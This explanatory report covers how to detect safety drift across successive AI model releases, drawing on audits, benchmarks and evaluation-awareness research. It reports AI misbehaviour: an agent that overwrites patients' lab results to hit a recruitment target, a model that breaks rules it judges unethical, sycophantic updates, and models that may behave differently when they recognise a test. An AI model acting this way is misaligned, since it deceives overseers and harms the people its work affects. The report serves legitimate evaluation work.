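In general, the minimum detectable drift is 2.8 standard errors, where the standard error is the typical size of the noise in a comparison. The 2.8 in the formula is the sum of 1.96, which sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and 0.84, which sets the chance of detecting a real change at 80%. For a 95% chance of detection, the minimum detectable drift is 1.29 times as large. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of stems, so halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many stems.

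A stem and its paraphrases count as one independent question, because a model that fails one version is more likely to fail the others. In Kaplan's data, this correlation increased the variance of a comparison up to threefold. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing models, corrects for this correlation and includes paired tests and a calculator for the number of questions needed.

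The table gives the minimum detectable drift in percentage points for comparisons in which Kaplan found little or no drift.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful vs. correct advice | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: correct advice vs. untouched model | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful vs. correct advice | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
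| Llama: correct advice vs. untouched model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The self-interest battery is most sensitive when testing Qwen with reasoning on, where it can detect drifts of around 3 points. Qwen gives the aligned answer about 95% of the time in that setting, so its answers vary little. In the noisier settings, the same 30 stems can detect only drifts of about 6.5 to 11 points or more, and detecting a 5-point drift would take 50 to 140 stems. The harmful-request battery is the least sensitive, with a smallest detectable drift of 11 to 23 points across all the comparisons.

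That last range matters most for safeguards. The release rule in the toy example allowed a loss of three refusals in a hundred. Kaplan's harmful-request battery has 35 questions, and by the square-root rule it would need between 480 and 2,100 to detect a loss of that size. Tests of models that carry out tasks with software tools can be just as coarse. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) plans an experiment with 288 paired situations, each run three times, and calculates that it could detect a difference of 8 to 10 points. An earlier draft gave 4 to 5 points, which the formula did not support.

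### Four releases that each lose two points

Suppose a developer's 30-stem battery has a minimum detectable drift of 6.5 points, the figure for Qwen with reasoning off, and each release loses 2 points. The standard error is then 6.5 / 2.8, or about 2.3 points, which can be used to calculate the chance of detecting the loss at each release.

| Release | Loss against previous version | Chance of detection | Loss against original | Chance of detection |
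|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14% | 2 | 14% |
| 2 | 2 | 14% | 4 | 41% |
| 3 | 2 | 14% | 6 | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 14% | 8 | 93% |

No single step exceeds the 6.5-point limit, but the total does by the fourth release. Detecting a single 2-point step with 80% probability would take 30 × (6.5 / 2)² stems, or about 317. With six paraphrases per stem and two answers to each paraphrase, each version would need about 3,800 replies instead of 360. An anchored comparison needs no extra stems, but the developer could ship three weakened releases before the total passes the limit.

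The calculation assumes the new stems are as informative as the old ones, every release scores lower than the last on the same battery, and all versions run under the same conditions. It also assumes the noise stays constant, which is optimistic. Kaplan's figure rises from 6.5 to 8.0 points when the comparison is with a slightly harmful copy of the same model, and at 8.0 the fourth release would only just reach the limit.

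Repeated testing raises the limit further. A developer who uses three batteries to compare each release with the original, the previous version and the best version so far makes nine comparisons per release. If these were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one false alarm per release. The strictest standard correction for multiple comparisons raises the limit from 6.5 points to about 8.4, and the total loss then exceeds the limit at the fifth release.

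Besides writing hundreds of stems, testers can improve precision by asking the same questions more often. Wang found that randomness in the answers usually outweighs variation between questions in paired comparisons, so repetition can help a great deal. It helps less where the paraphrases of a stem tend to fail together, because 30 stems still represent at most 30 situations.

### When a battery finds no drift

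A test that finds no significant drift may be too small to find any. For each such result, Kaplan therefore reports an equivalence bound, which is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. For Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice, with reasoning on, measured drift was −1.2 points and the bound was 2.9, so the battery could rule out a self-interest drift of 5 points. With 25% harmful advice and reasoning off, the measured drift of −4.7 points was not statistically significant, but the bound was 9.2, so the model could have lost 9 points.

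The distinction should affect how developers write release rules. A rule that blocks a model only when a test finds a significant loss favours small batteries, because noisier tests are easier to pass. Someone who wanted safeguards to erode could do a lot to help that happen by cutting the number of questions. The opposite rule passes a model only if the worst loss consistent with the data is within the tolerance margin, so a small battery would block good models too. Avoiding this can take a much larger battery. For the experiment with 288 paired situations, *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* estimates that a 5-point margin would require about 1,500 effectively independent pairs.

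### Thirty points of drift hidden by reasoning

Kaplan's most surprising result concerns whether reasoning is on or off, a setting that many operators change to save time and money. The table shows self-interest drift for Llama and for the same trained copies of Qwen with reasoning on and off.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
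| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At 75% harmful, the drift was 1.2 points with reasoning on, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 30.4 points with reasoning off, even though the weights were identical. The 75% copy gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

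Very little reasoning was enough to hide the change. In a separate run, Kaplan cut Qwen's reasoning off after 256 tokens (word fragments, so a paragraph or two), and the drift at 75% harmful fell from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide some of the drift. Misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer made up less than 2% of replies, so that pattern doesn't explain the lower drift. One plausible explanation is that the harmful training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly. Reasoning may also allow the original safety training to influence the answer again.

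It is unclear how far this applies to commercial models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, with reasoning on and off, and found that rates of open non-compliance changed by at most 1.5 points. But those models had no further training after release, while Kaplan's gap appeared after later training that covered only direct answers. The direction of the effect can also vary. In the Qwen-3 family, *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning made the smallest model riskier, mid-sized models safer and the largest model riskier again. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models set to reason more were slightly more likely to exploit loopholes in their tasks.

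*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that models with a reasoning switch only partly stop reasoning when a user turns the switch off. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B wrote about 4,000 tokens per answer with the switch off and about 11,400 with it on.

Run settings therefore belong to the original baseline along with the model and the questions. A developer who tested the first version with reasoning off and the tenth with it on could miss a 30-point loss, or even report an improvement. The record should state whether reasoning was on, how long the model could reason, and what happened when it ran out of tokens. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked the question again. A later experiment suggested that this had hidden part of the drift. The safest practice is to test every version with reasoning on and with it off.

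These results come from two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, with one training run for most of the doses. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately, using one narrow kind of data at a time. A commercial update changes many things at once, so its effects may be more diffuse or partly cancel out. The experiments show that the method works and that a reasoning setting can hide a large change. Measuring how much drift real updates cause will require audits of released models.

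### Running the original beside the new model

Kaplan's scores for the untouched Qwen varied by up to about 3 points from one rented server to another, which is more than the loss from one release in the four-release example. A developer could save money by running the original model once and comparing every later version with its stored scores, but differences between servers could then hide a real loss or be mistaken for one.

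The largest gap between servers shrank from 2.8 points to 0.3 when Kaplan excluded replies that misunderstood the question. But hardware does change answers. In the earlier study, Kaplan ran one unmodified model on two machines with random choice switched off, and the outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens because the machines added long series of numbers in different orders and rounded differently. Messing cites work in which infrastructure differences alone made accuracy vary with a standard deviation of up to nine points.

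Adding more questions does not remove the difference between servers. With 317 stems, a developer would measure that difference very precisely and might report it as erosion, or a shift in the other direction might cancel out a real loss. A developer can avoid this by rerunning the original model alongside each new one, on the same server and with the same software and judge. This requires the original to still be available, and developers regularly retire old models.

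### Reading drift from inside the model

Anyone with access to a model's weights can also look for drift without judging any answers. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measures drift along directions associated with seven traits, including harmlessness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). To find each direction, the researchers run the original model under contrasting instructions, for example to be safe or to ignore all safety limits, and record its activations, the numbers passing through one of its layers. The direction is the difference between the average activations under the two instructions. During training, they run 115 neutral prompts through each saved version of the model and calculate how far it has moved from the original along each direction.

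The comparison is anchored to the original model, which supplies both the directions and the starting point. On 468 saved versions of four small models, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous training runs, it gave a warning at least as early as the behavioural tests. The total distance moved was a poor guide by itself. Two Llama runs had moved equally far along the main direction of drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. The full seven-trait profile distinguished the two runs.

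Kaplan ran the same published code on the medical models. Qwen's internal reading for power-seeking rose steadily with the harmful share of the training data. At 75% harmful, it had reached 71% of its full shift, while the answers with reasoning on showed no change. But training on correct advice alone moved the reading about twice as far as adding the harmful content did, even though the model's answers didn't become more self-interested. Two training runs on identical data also differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. Internal readings therefore work best as a quick check to help a developer decide when to run the full battery. Nghiem and colleagues recommend them for that purpose and warn that a different model or training method may require recalibration. Outside auditors of closed models can't use internal readings, but they can get some of the same information by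 testing with reasoning off, if the developer lets them.

### Models that recognise the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in the test as it does with real users. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (*EvalDetectBench*, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The scores ranged from 76% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. In every family of closed models they studied, the newest release scored highest.

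That trend is a problem for an anchored comparison. If the original model can't recognise the battery and the tenth version can, the tenth may refuse harmful requests in the test but answer them when they come from users. Its score would then match the original's even though its behaviour had worsened. Running the original beside it or adding more stems wouldn't help.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but left open whether they act on that recognition. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed its compliance with harmful requests. But in *models may behave worse when eval aware*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Google's Gemini behaved unethically almost as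 often when its reasoning showed that it took the scenario for a simulation as when it did not. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and found that evaluation awareness covers at least three weakly related abilities, so a low score on one is a poor predictor of scores on the others.

Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test. The stems that looked most like tests drifted no less than the rest, and there was no drift in the condition where Qwen mentioned being tested most often (75% of cases). This suggests that the main results were not caused by models recognizing the test. Kaplan did not test a model that hides drift on purpose, so this evidence doesn't cover that case.

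Developers often measure how frequently a model says it is being tested. Anthropic found that its Sonnet 5 said so significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested that it did not always put into words, so a low rate is only weak evidence that a model is unaware. A high rate can still be reason enough not to evaluate a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model because it mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

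A more useful check compares the rate in tests with the rate in ordinary use, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does for a newly released model. The two rates were similar except on tests that try to trick the model into breaking its rules. Evaluators can also make the tests more realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulation of a coding assistant working inside an AI company, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models in the simulation considered the possibility of a test much less often.

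A developer that can still run the original model can add more realistic questions while keeping the fixed battery, because a paired comparison only requires that both versions answer the same questions on the same day. The developer could keep the old battery for continuity, add requests drawn from recent real use that neither model has seen, and give both sets to both models.

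## What audits of successive released models have found

Several research groups have run the same tests on successive released versions of AI models to find out what ordinary updates change. Their results are mixed. Most of the studies cover only two versions of each model, so they can't show whether changes accumulate over several updates.

### Three generations of four open models

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, four families of open models, whose weights anyone can download. The twelve models have 6 to 12 billion parameters, and successive generations appeared up to nine months apart. Each model answered the same 200 questions from each of five public benchmarks, with three wordings of the instructions. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs cover social stereotypes, and ToxiGen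 covers hateful text. XSTest checks whether a model can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

Of the five tests, only TruthfulQA is close to its standard version. The differences matter most for ToxiGen and XSTest, the two safety benchmarks. For these, Fan and colleagues asked the models yes-or-no questions and marked the answers against labels they derived by rule from the datasets. The scores are therefore indirect evidence about refusals, because a model can misjudge whether a request is harmful and still decline it.

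The main result is that benchmark scores changed by an average of 8.0 points, up or down, from one release to the next. This average covers 40 comparisons, from two updates in each of four model families on five benchmarks. Scores fell in 19 of them. By a rough calculation, random variation alone would have produced an average change of about 2.2 points. Growth in model size doesn't explain the changes, since the average was still 7.7 points where the size stayed the same.

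Fan and colleagues did not compare the third generation with the first, but their full table of scores makes the comparison possible. Scores on the two safety benchmarks changed as follows, in percentage points.

| Family | Benchmark | First to second | Second to third | First to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | ToxiGen | +9.5 | +13.0 | +22.5 |
| Yi | XSTest | +13.6 | +9.5 | +23.1 |
| Qwen | ToxiGen | −5.3 | −4.3 | −9.6 |
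| Qwen | XSTest | −8.7 | −1.8 | −10.5 |
| Mistral | ToxiGen | −5.2 | +6.5 | +1.3 |
| Mistral | XSTest | −3.3 | +0.4 | −2.9 |
| Gemma | ToxiGen | +5.6 | +1.5 | +7.1 |
| Gemma | XSTest | +13.6 | −0.8 | +12.8 |

Across all five benchmarks, scores moved up or down by an average of 10.8 points from the first generation to the third, and 7 of the 20 scores fell. The changes from first to second and from second to third generation, counted separately, add up to 16.0 points on average, so about a third of the movement cancelled out.

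Qwen's scores show why a developer needs to compare each model with both its predecessor and the original. With a tolerance margin of 6 points, its ToxiGen score would have passed at each update but failed against the original, as in the toy example. Its BBQ score rose by 24.3 points in the second generation and fell by 22.0 in the third, ending 2.3 points above where it started. That drop would have failed the comparison with the second generation but not the comparison with the original.

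The change from one generation to the next in this audit is much bigger than an update in the toy example. Developers may change the training data, model size and instruction training all at once between generations, so an 8-point difference doesn't show how much a routine update would change the score. Fan and colleagues also kept only the totals for each test, so nobody can run the paired comparison of individual answers that would separate real change from noise more precisely. They conclude only that a developer should measure these scores again at every substantial release and publish them with the exact version and date.

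### When refusals disappear

Commercial models are harder to audit, but Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested eight releases in two phases. The first phase covered GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus, and the second a later model from each family. Twenty-six professional red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) wrote 726 prompts: 334 on illegal activities, 256 on unethical behaviour and 136 on disinformation. Half of the prompts combined text with an image, and each of these had a text-only version.

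Human raters scored every response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful) without knowing which model had produced it. They also marked generic replies such as "I can't help with that" as "default refusals". The table gives shares of the 82,256 ratings, calculated from the published counts.

| Older and newer model | Default refusals | Any harm | Moderate harm or worse | Extreme harm |
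|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 62.8% → 0.4% | 19.2% → 26.6% | 15.2% → 12.7% | 5.2% → 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 12.9% → 1.4% | 10.7% → 19.1% | 5.7% → 8.2% | 1.8% → 1.5% |
| Pixtral 12B → Large | 2.1% → 0.8% | 62.4% → 54.9% | 53.4% → 43.4% | 22.5% → 13.6% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Omni | 31.1% → 40.0% | 38.6% → 33.9% | 30.9% → 26.9% | 12.7% → 8.7% |

GPT's default refusals almost vanished, but harmless answers replaced most of them, rising from 18% to 73% of responses. A test battery that counted only refusals would have missed this and recorded the near-total loss of a safeguard. Harmful answers of any kind became more common, mainly because mildly harmful ones rose from 4% to 14%, while seriously harmful ones became less common. This is roughly what one would expect from OpenAI's move to safe completion.

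Claude's change looks smaller but is more worrying. Its default refusals fell by 11.5 points, while harmful answers rose by 8.5 and harmless ones by only 3.0. Ratings of moderate harm or worse also increased. The newer Claude was less safe than its predecessor by this measure, but it still gave harmful responses less often than the other three newer models.

GPT's rate of harmful responses rose from 9% to 27% for prompts with images but fell from 30% to 26% for text-only prompts. Averages hid this further shift, and an auditor who reran only the text prompts would have reported an improvement.

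Differences between raters may explain some of the rise in mild harm. Seventeen people rated the first phase and twelve the second, and raters disagreed most often about whether a response was harmless or mildly harmful. Ford and colleagues adjusted for differences between raters and still found more harm from the newer GPT and Claude models, but their statistical model did not fully converge. The study also reports conflicting success rates for attacks on the older models. For text-only prompts to GPT-4o, the main text gives 4.3% and an appendix gives 30%. The appendix figures match the counts of ratings.

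Ford and colleagues tested only two models from each family, so they cannot tell whether a change was sudden or gradual. They did not test GPT-4.1, for example, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

### Agents that break rules to reach a target

A model can also cause harm when nobody asks it to. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 scenarios in which an AI agent does a task on a simulated computer. The agent's instructions include ethical or legal rules and a numerical target that it can't reach honestly. In one scenario, an agent has to recruit at least 50 patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file are eligible. The model MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the laboratory results of the 25 ineligible patients, on the grounds that the results were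 probably data entry errors.

Each scenario has one version that orders the agent to reach the target and another that only mentions how much depends on reaching it, so each model has 80 runs. Four AI judges score each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counts as a violation. Scores that a model gives its own runs are excluded. In 96.5% of cases, at least three of the four judges agreed on whether the run was a violation.

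The 2026 version of the benchmark compares nine newer models with predecessors from 2025 on the same scenarios. Changes are in percentage points.

| Family | Versions | Violation rate | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% → 62.8% | +22.8 | +11.3 to +34.8 |
| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% → 21.2% | +14.9 | +4.9 to +26.2 |
| Qwen (small) | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% → 43.8% | +4.5 | −11.8 to +21.2 |
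| Kimi K2 | 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% → 33.8% | +1.2 | −11.2 to +15.0 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% → 0.0% | −1.3 | −3.9 to 0.0 |
| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% → 25.0% | −5.4 | −20.0 to +9.3 |
| MiniMax M | 2 → 2.7 | 42.5% → 35.9% | −6.6 | −15.0 to +1.8 |
| Qwen (large) | 3-Max → 3.6-Max | 35.4% → 28.8% | −6.7 | −22.3 to +9.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% → 43.8% | −11.8 | −26.0 to +2.3 |

Violation rates fell in five families and rose in four, but the intervals exclude zero only for the increases in Grok and GPT. The interval widths imply that the benchmark can reliably detect only changes of at least about 12 to 24 points, except for Claude, whose rates are close to zero. The other seven results are therefore compatible with anything from a clear improvement to no change, and in several cases with substantial worsening. The average severity score fell clearly for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini,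 so their newer versions seem to do less damage on these tasks even if they don't break the rules less often.

GPT's violations rose from 5 to 17 per roughly 80 runs. GPT-5.5 broke the rules more often when the prompt only mentioned the target (25%) than when it ordered the agent to reach it (17.5%), so simple obedience doesn't explain the increase. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain it either, since GPT-5.5 labelled 14 of the 17 violations as unethical when it later judged its own runs.

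This audit also makes only one comparison per family, and some of the pairs are far apart. OpenAI's release notes list GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.4 between the two GPT models. The published results show that GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.1, which is what an anchored comparison is for. They don't show whether the 14.9-point difference came from one bad release or from four small steps that each looked acceptable. Testing the three versions in between would show which.

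The choice of scenarios also has a large effect. The models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in 4.5% when doing nearly the same statistical work for a research grant renewal. The same update could therefore produce very different results depending on which kind of scenario makes up most of the test battery.

### Stable compared with other families

One large audit appears to contradict the others. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran 21 open models on four safety benchmarks and collected more than seven million responses. Two AI judges sorted each response into refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. From these labels, they calculated how often each model refused harmless requests and how often it produced harmful content in response to toxic ones. These two error rates were almost unrelated across the models,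 so a high refusal rate did not indicate that a model was safe.

Within a model family, the rates of unnecessary refusal and harmful compliance changed little. From Llama-2-7B through Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, unnecessary refusals on ToxiGen rose from 6.6% to 8.6%, while harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. Qwen models rarely refused harmless requests in any generation, and their harmful compliance fell slightly from Qwen 1.5 to Qwen 2.5. Both comparisons start from the first version tested in each family. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that one version is reasonably representative of its family, as long as the developer's training goals stay the same.

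But in *The Moving Target*, Qwen's ToxiGen score fell by 9.6 points over the same generations. Both findings can be right because Fan and colleagues marked yes-or-no answers against labels, while Al Hasan and Biswas had judges read what the models wrote. Qwen 2.5 may have become worse at giving the expected label without becoming more willing to write hateful text. Written responses matter more for safeguards, so the drop in Qwen's score is weak evidence that its safeguards eroded.

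The evidence for stability is limited as well. With so few generations per family, the differences between families were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for unnecessary refusals and 0.14 for harmful compliance). The two judges also disagreed substantially about which responses were harmful. When every generation has a harmful compliance rate near zero, the prompts may be too easy to show whether safeguards have weakened on harder requests.

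"Stable" here also means stable in comparison with other families. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found the same pattern over a much shorter period, with chatbots scoring political actions repeatedly in the weeks before the US midterm elections. After 25 days, the scores of four model configurations had shifted by 0.46 to 0.62 on average, less than their same-day differences from other models, which were 0.67 to 0.88. This is reassuring for someone choosing between chatbots, but detecting cumulative erosion requires comparing a model with its own original version, because a Llama model could lose many refusals and still refuse more than any Qwen model.

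### The same name, tested twice

A model that changes without changing its name is harder to audit than one released under a new name, as GPT-5.5 was after GPT-5.1. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of unannounced change. In product drift, the provider serves a different model under the same name. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it delivers it. Either way, an earlier audit result no longer describes what people are using, and readers can't tell from the result alone that it is out of date.

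Kirgis and colleagues found the reversal under a name of this kind, gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI offers so that outsiders can test the model in ChatGPT. A grader reviewed conversations from 14 opening prompts and recorded good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. In mid-August 2025, bad behaviours outnumbered good ones by about ten to one. In early October, good behaviours outnumbered bad ones by a similar factor.

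Kirgis and colleagues compared results from two dates and had no earlier version to retest. But they also tested GPT-4o under its equivalent name on both dates and got roughly the same results, which suggests that the change came from the model and not from the test. OpenAI's notes for 3 October describe an update that trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress and calm such conversations down. The timing fits, although nobody has shown that this update caused the reversal. If it did, OpenAI deliberately strengthened a safeguard.

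The study also casts doubt on audits that test a model only through its programming interface, as most do. GPT-4o's bad behaviours were nearly twice as intense through the interface as on the ChatGPT website, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5 showed a smaller gap in the opposite direction. An auditor could therefore track the programming interface for years and still miss a change that affects ordinary users.

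A name ending in "latest" indicates that the model may change. Some providers also offer dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed, but these have given inconsistent results too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a version of GPT-4o dated August 2024 as an evaluator and measured how strongly its preferences influenced other AI agents. The influence was strong in eight runs in May 2026 but exactly zero in eight identical runs in June. The researchers consider an unannounced update the only plausible explanation, though a fault somewhere between the model and the test software could also produce an exact zero in every run.

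*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) retested a fixed version of a commercial model and found that it had begun to refuse two questions about veterinary matters. One measure of bias had halved, while a related one had not changed. The model's weights were supposed to be the same, but the provider reserves the right to change the systems around them, including safety classifiers and the router that directs requests. The model had also written out its reasoning in 59% of runs in June, but did so in 100% when the researchers later tried to recreate the original conditions.

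Such changes are a problem for anchored comparisons of closed models, because the "original" may have changed by the time an outsider reruns it through the provider's service.

### Two updates that OpenAI withdrew

Company reports can explain why a model changed, which outside audits cannot. The most informative is OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI staff test many minor adjustments to the training process independently, then combine them into a single model and evaluate it for launch. OpenAI wrote that the changes in this update, which included adjustments involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, "had looked beneficial individually".

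Testing the combined model should in principle have exposed this, but the safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, not flattery. OpenAI also tried the update on a small share of users and compared their reactions with reactions to the existing model. This comparison with the previous version measured whether people liked the answers. People often like flattery, so it favoured the change that OpenAI later had to undo.

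The rollback took about 24 hours and restored the version immediately before the update. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness, and staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time. The company did not report how the restored version compared with the original. If earlier updates had each made the model slightly more flattering, the rollback would not have undone those changes.

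OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when users like the model, and to announce subtle updates as well as large ones. It also concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". None of these promises includes a comparison with a fixed original baseline.

The company has published much less about the o4-mini version that it withdrew in June 2025 after a rise in content flags. The single sentence in its release notes doesn't give the size of the increase, the kind of content or whether the flags were correct. The update was meant to change the length of responses, so some of the increase might have come from longer answers, which give a monitor more text to flag. The case shows that monitoring real use can catch problems that pre-release tests miss, but it works best for sudden changes. If flags rise slightly with each update and staff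 compare each week only with the one before, every increase may look normal.

The same notes describe a third mistake. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at the standard and light settings, and unintentionally at the extended setting too. It restored the extended setting on 4 February, so for more than three weeks anyone testing that setting was testing a configuration OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI reported no effect on safety, but Kaplan's experiments found that the amount of reasoning can determine whether a weakened disposition shows.

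### Whether anyone removed safeguards on purpose

The audits are good evidence that safety does not improve steadily with each release. In *The Moving Target*, safety fell nearly as often as it rose, and the only two clear changes in violation rates on ODCV-Bench were for the worse. The audits are also evidence against a general decline. Serious harm fell in three of the four families that Ford and colleagues tested, and violation rates rose by an average of only 1.3 points across the nine ODCV-Bench pairs. A buyer or regulator should not assume that a new version is safer or less safe without testing it.

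None of this evidence shows deliberate stepwise removal. Gradually removing a safeguard would probably make the same score fall at one release after another. Only two of these audits cover three or more generations, and Al Hasan and Biswas found no such decline in Llama or Qwen. In *The Moving Target*, 4 of the 20 scores fell at both updates: Qwen's two safety scores, Gemma's on TruthfulQA and Yi's on CrowS-Pairs. Ten scores fell at the first update and nine at the second, so four or five would be expected to fall at both by chance.

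Even a longer run of falling scores would not reveal a motive. The scores could be the same whether a company wanted fewer needless refusals because customers complained about them or an executive wanted a compliant model. Distinguishing these motives would require internal records of who proposed each change and why. In the two cases where OpenAI explained why it withdrew an update, it described a mistake and reversed it within days. Someone secretly trying to weaken safeguards would do the opposite, but companies choose which mistakes to publish.

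The audits could easily have missed a deliberate effort to weaken safeguards. None of their test batteries has a category for requests to help someone seize power illegitimately, so a model could have stopped refusing those requests entirely without affecting any score reported here. Auditors have also compared only two versions at a time of the commercial models, which a plotter would have most reason to weaken.

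## Keeping the original baseline usable for years

A study that follows a commercial model through many versions takes years, and developers often withdraw the first version before the last one comes out. What the developer and the auditor kept then determines whether anyone can still run an anchored comparison.

### What an auditor has to keep

The original model is the most valuable thing to keep, either as a copy of its weights or through guaranteed access to a copy that someone else runs. An auditor also needs the exact prompts and system prompt, the settings for randomness, reasoning and answer length, the scoring rules, and the judge model. A commercial judge can also be withdrawn, so an open model whose weights the auditor can store is safer.

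Auditors should keep the model's responses as well as the scores. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, collected 495,936 responses, mostly to requests for help in gaining power or taking it from others. They plan to publish every request, the settings, the judge's instructions and its verdict on each response, but only 60 of the responses. Outsiders will be able to check the statistics, but if someone later finds that the judge was too lenient, they won't be able to rescore the original responses with a better judge.

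The record should also show which model produced each answer. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators who gave Claude Fable 5 long agent tasks found that it sometimes switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the response, so an auditor who kept only the responses would attribute Opus's behaviour to Fable.

Stored answers cost little to keep, and they outlast the model. If a developer reclassifies 20 kinds of request, as in the toy example, anyone with both models' stored answers can score them under both the old and new rules. But stored answers cover only the questions asked at the time, and comparing them with new answers reintroduces the problem of differences between servers. Rerunning the original model avoids both problems.

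There is no good substitute for rerunning the original model in conversational tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an automated audit in which an AI investigator probes the model over many turns and can change course, rewind or start again. A stored transcript can't show how the original would have replied to messages that the investigator wrote for a later model. An auditor repeating the audit would also need both investigators that Anthropic used, Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards, because the investigator is part of the test.

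An auditor who expects to lose the original can ask it a few thousand extra questions beforehand and hold the questions and answers in reserve. Each later test can then include some unpublished questions that the original has already answered.

### Who can still run a retired model

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT. It removed them on 13 February, along with GPT-5. The API, the programming interface that most auditors use, did not change that day, but four days later OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest from it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also set 23 October as the shutdown date for the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

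In November 2026, OpenAI still listed two GPT-4o versions, from August and November 2024. Both will shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice. Its policy promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown.

These dates affect several published audits. The table shows when each model leaves its developer's own API.

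| Model | Used by | API access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Ford and colleagues | 28 October 2025 |
| gpt-5-chat-latest | Kirgis and colleagues | 23 July 2026 |
| GPT-5 | Ford and colleagues | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | ODCV-Bench | 1 April 2027 |

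Kirgis and colleagues found a reversal that nobody outside OpenAI can now investigate by rerunning the model under that name. Anyone who wants to know which release between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 raised the rate of rule-breaking has until April to rerun GPT-5.1.

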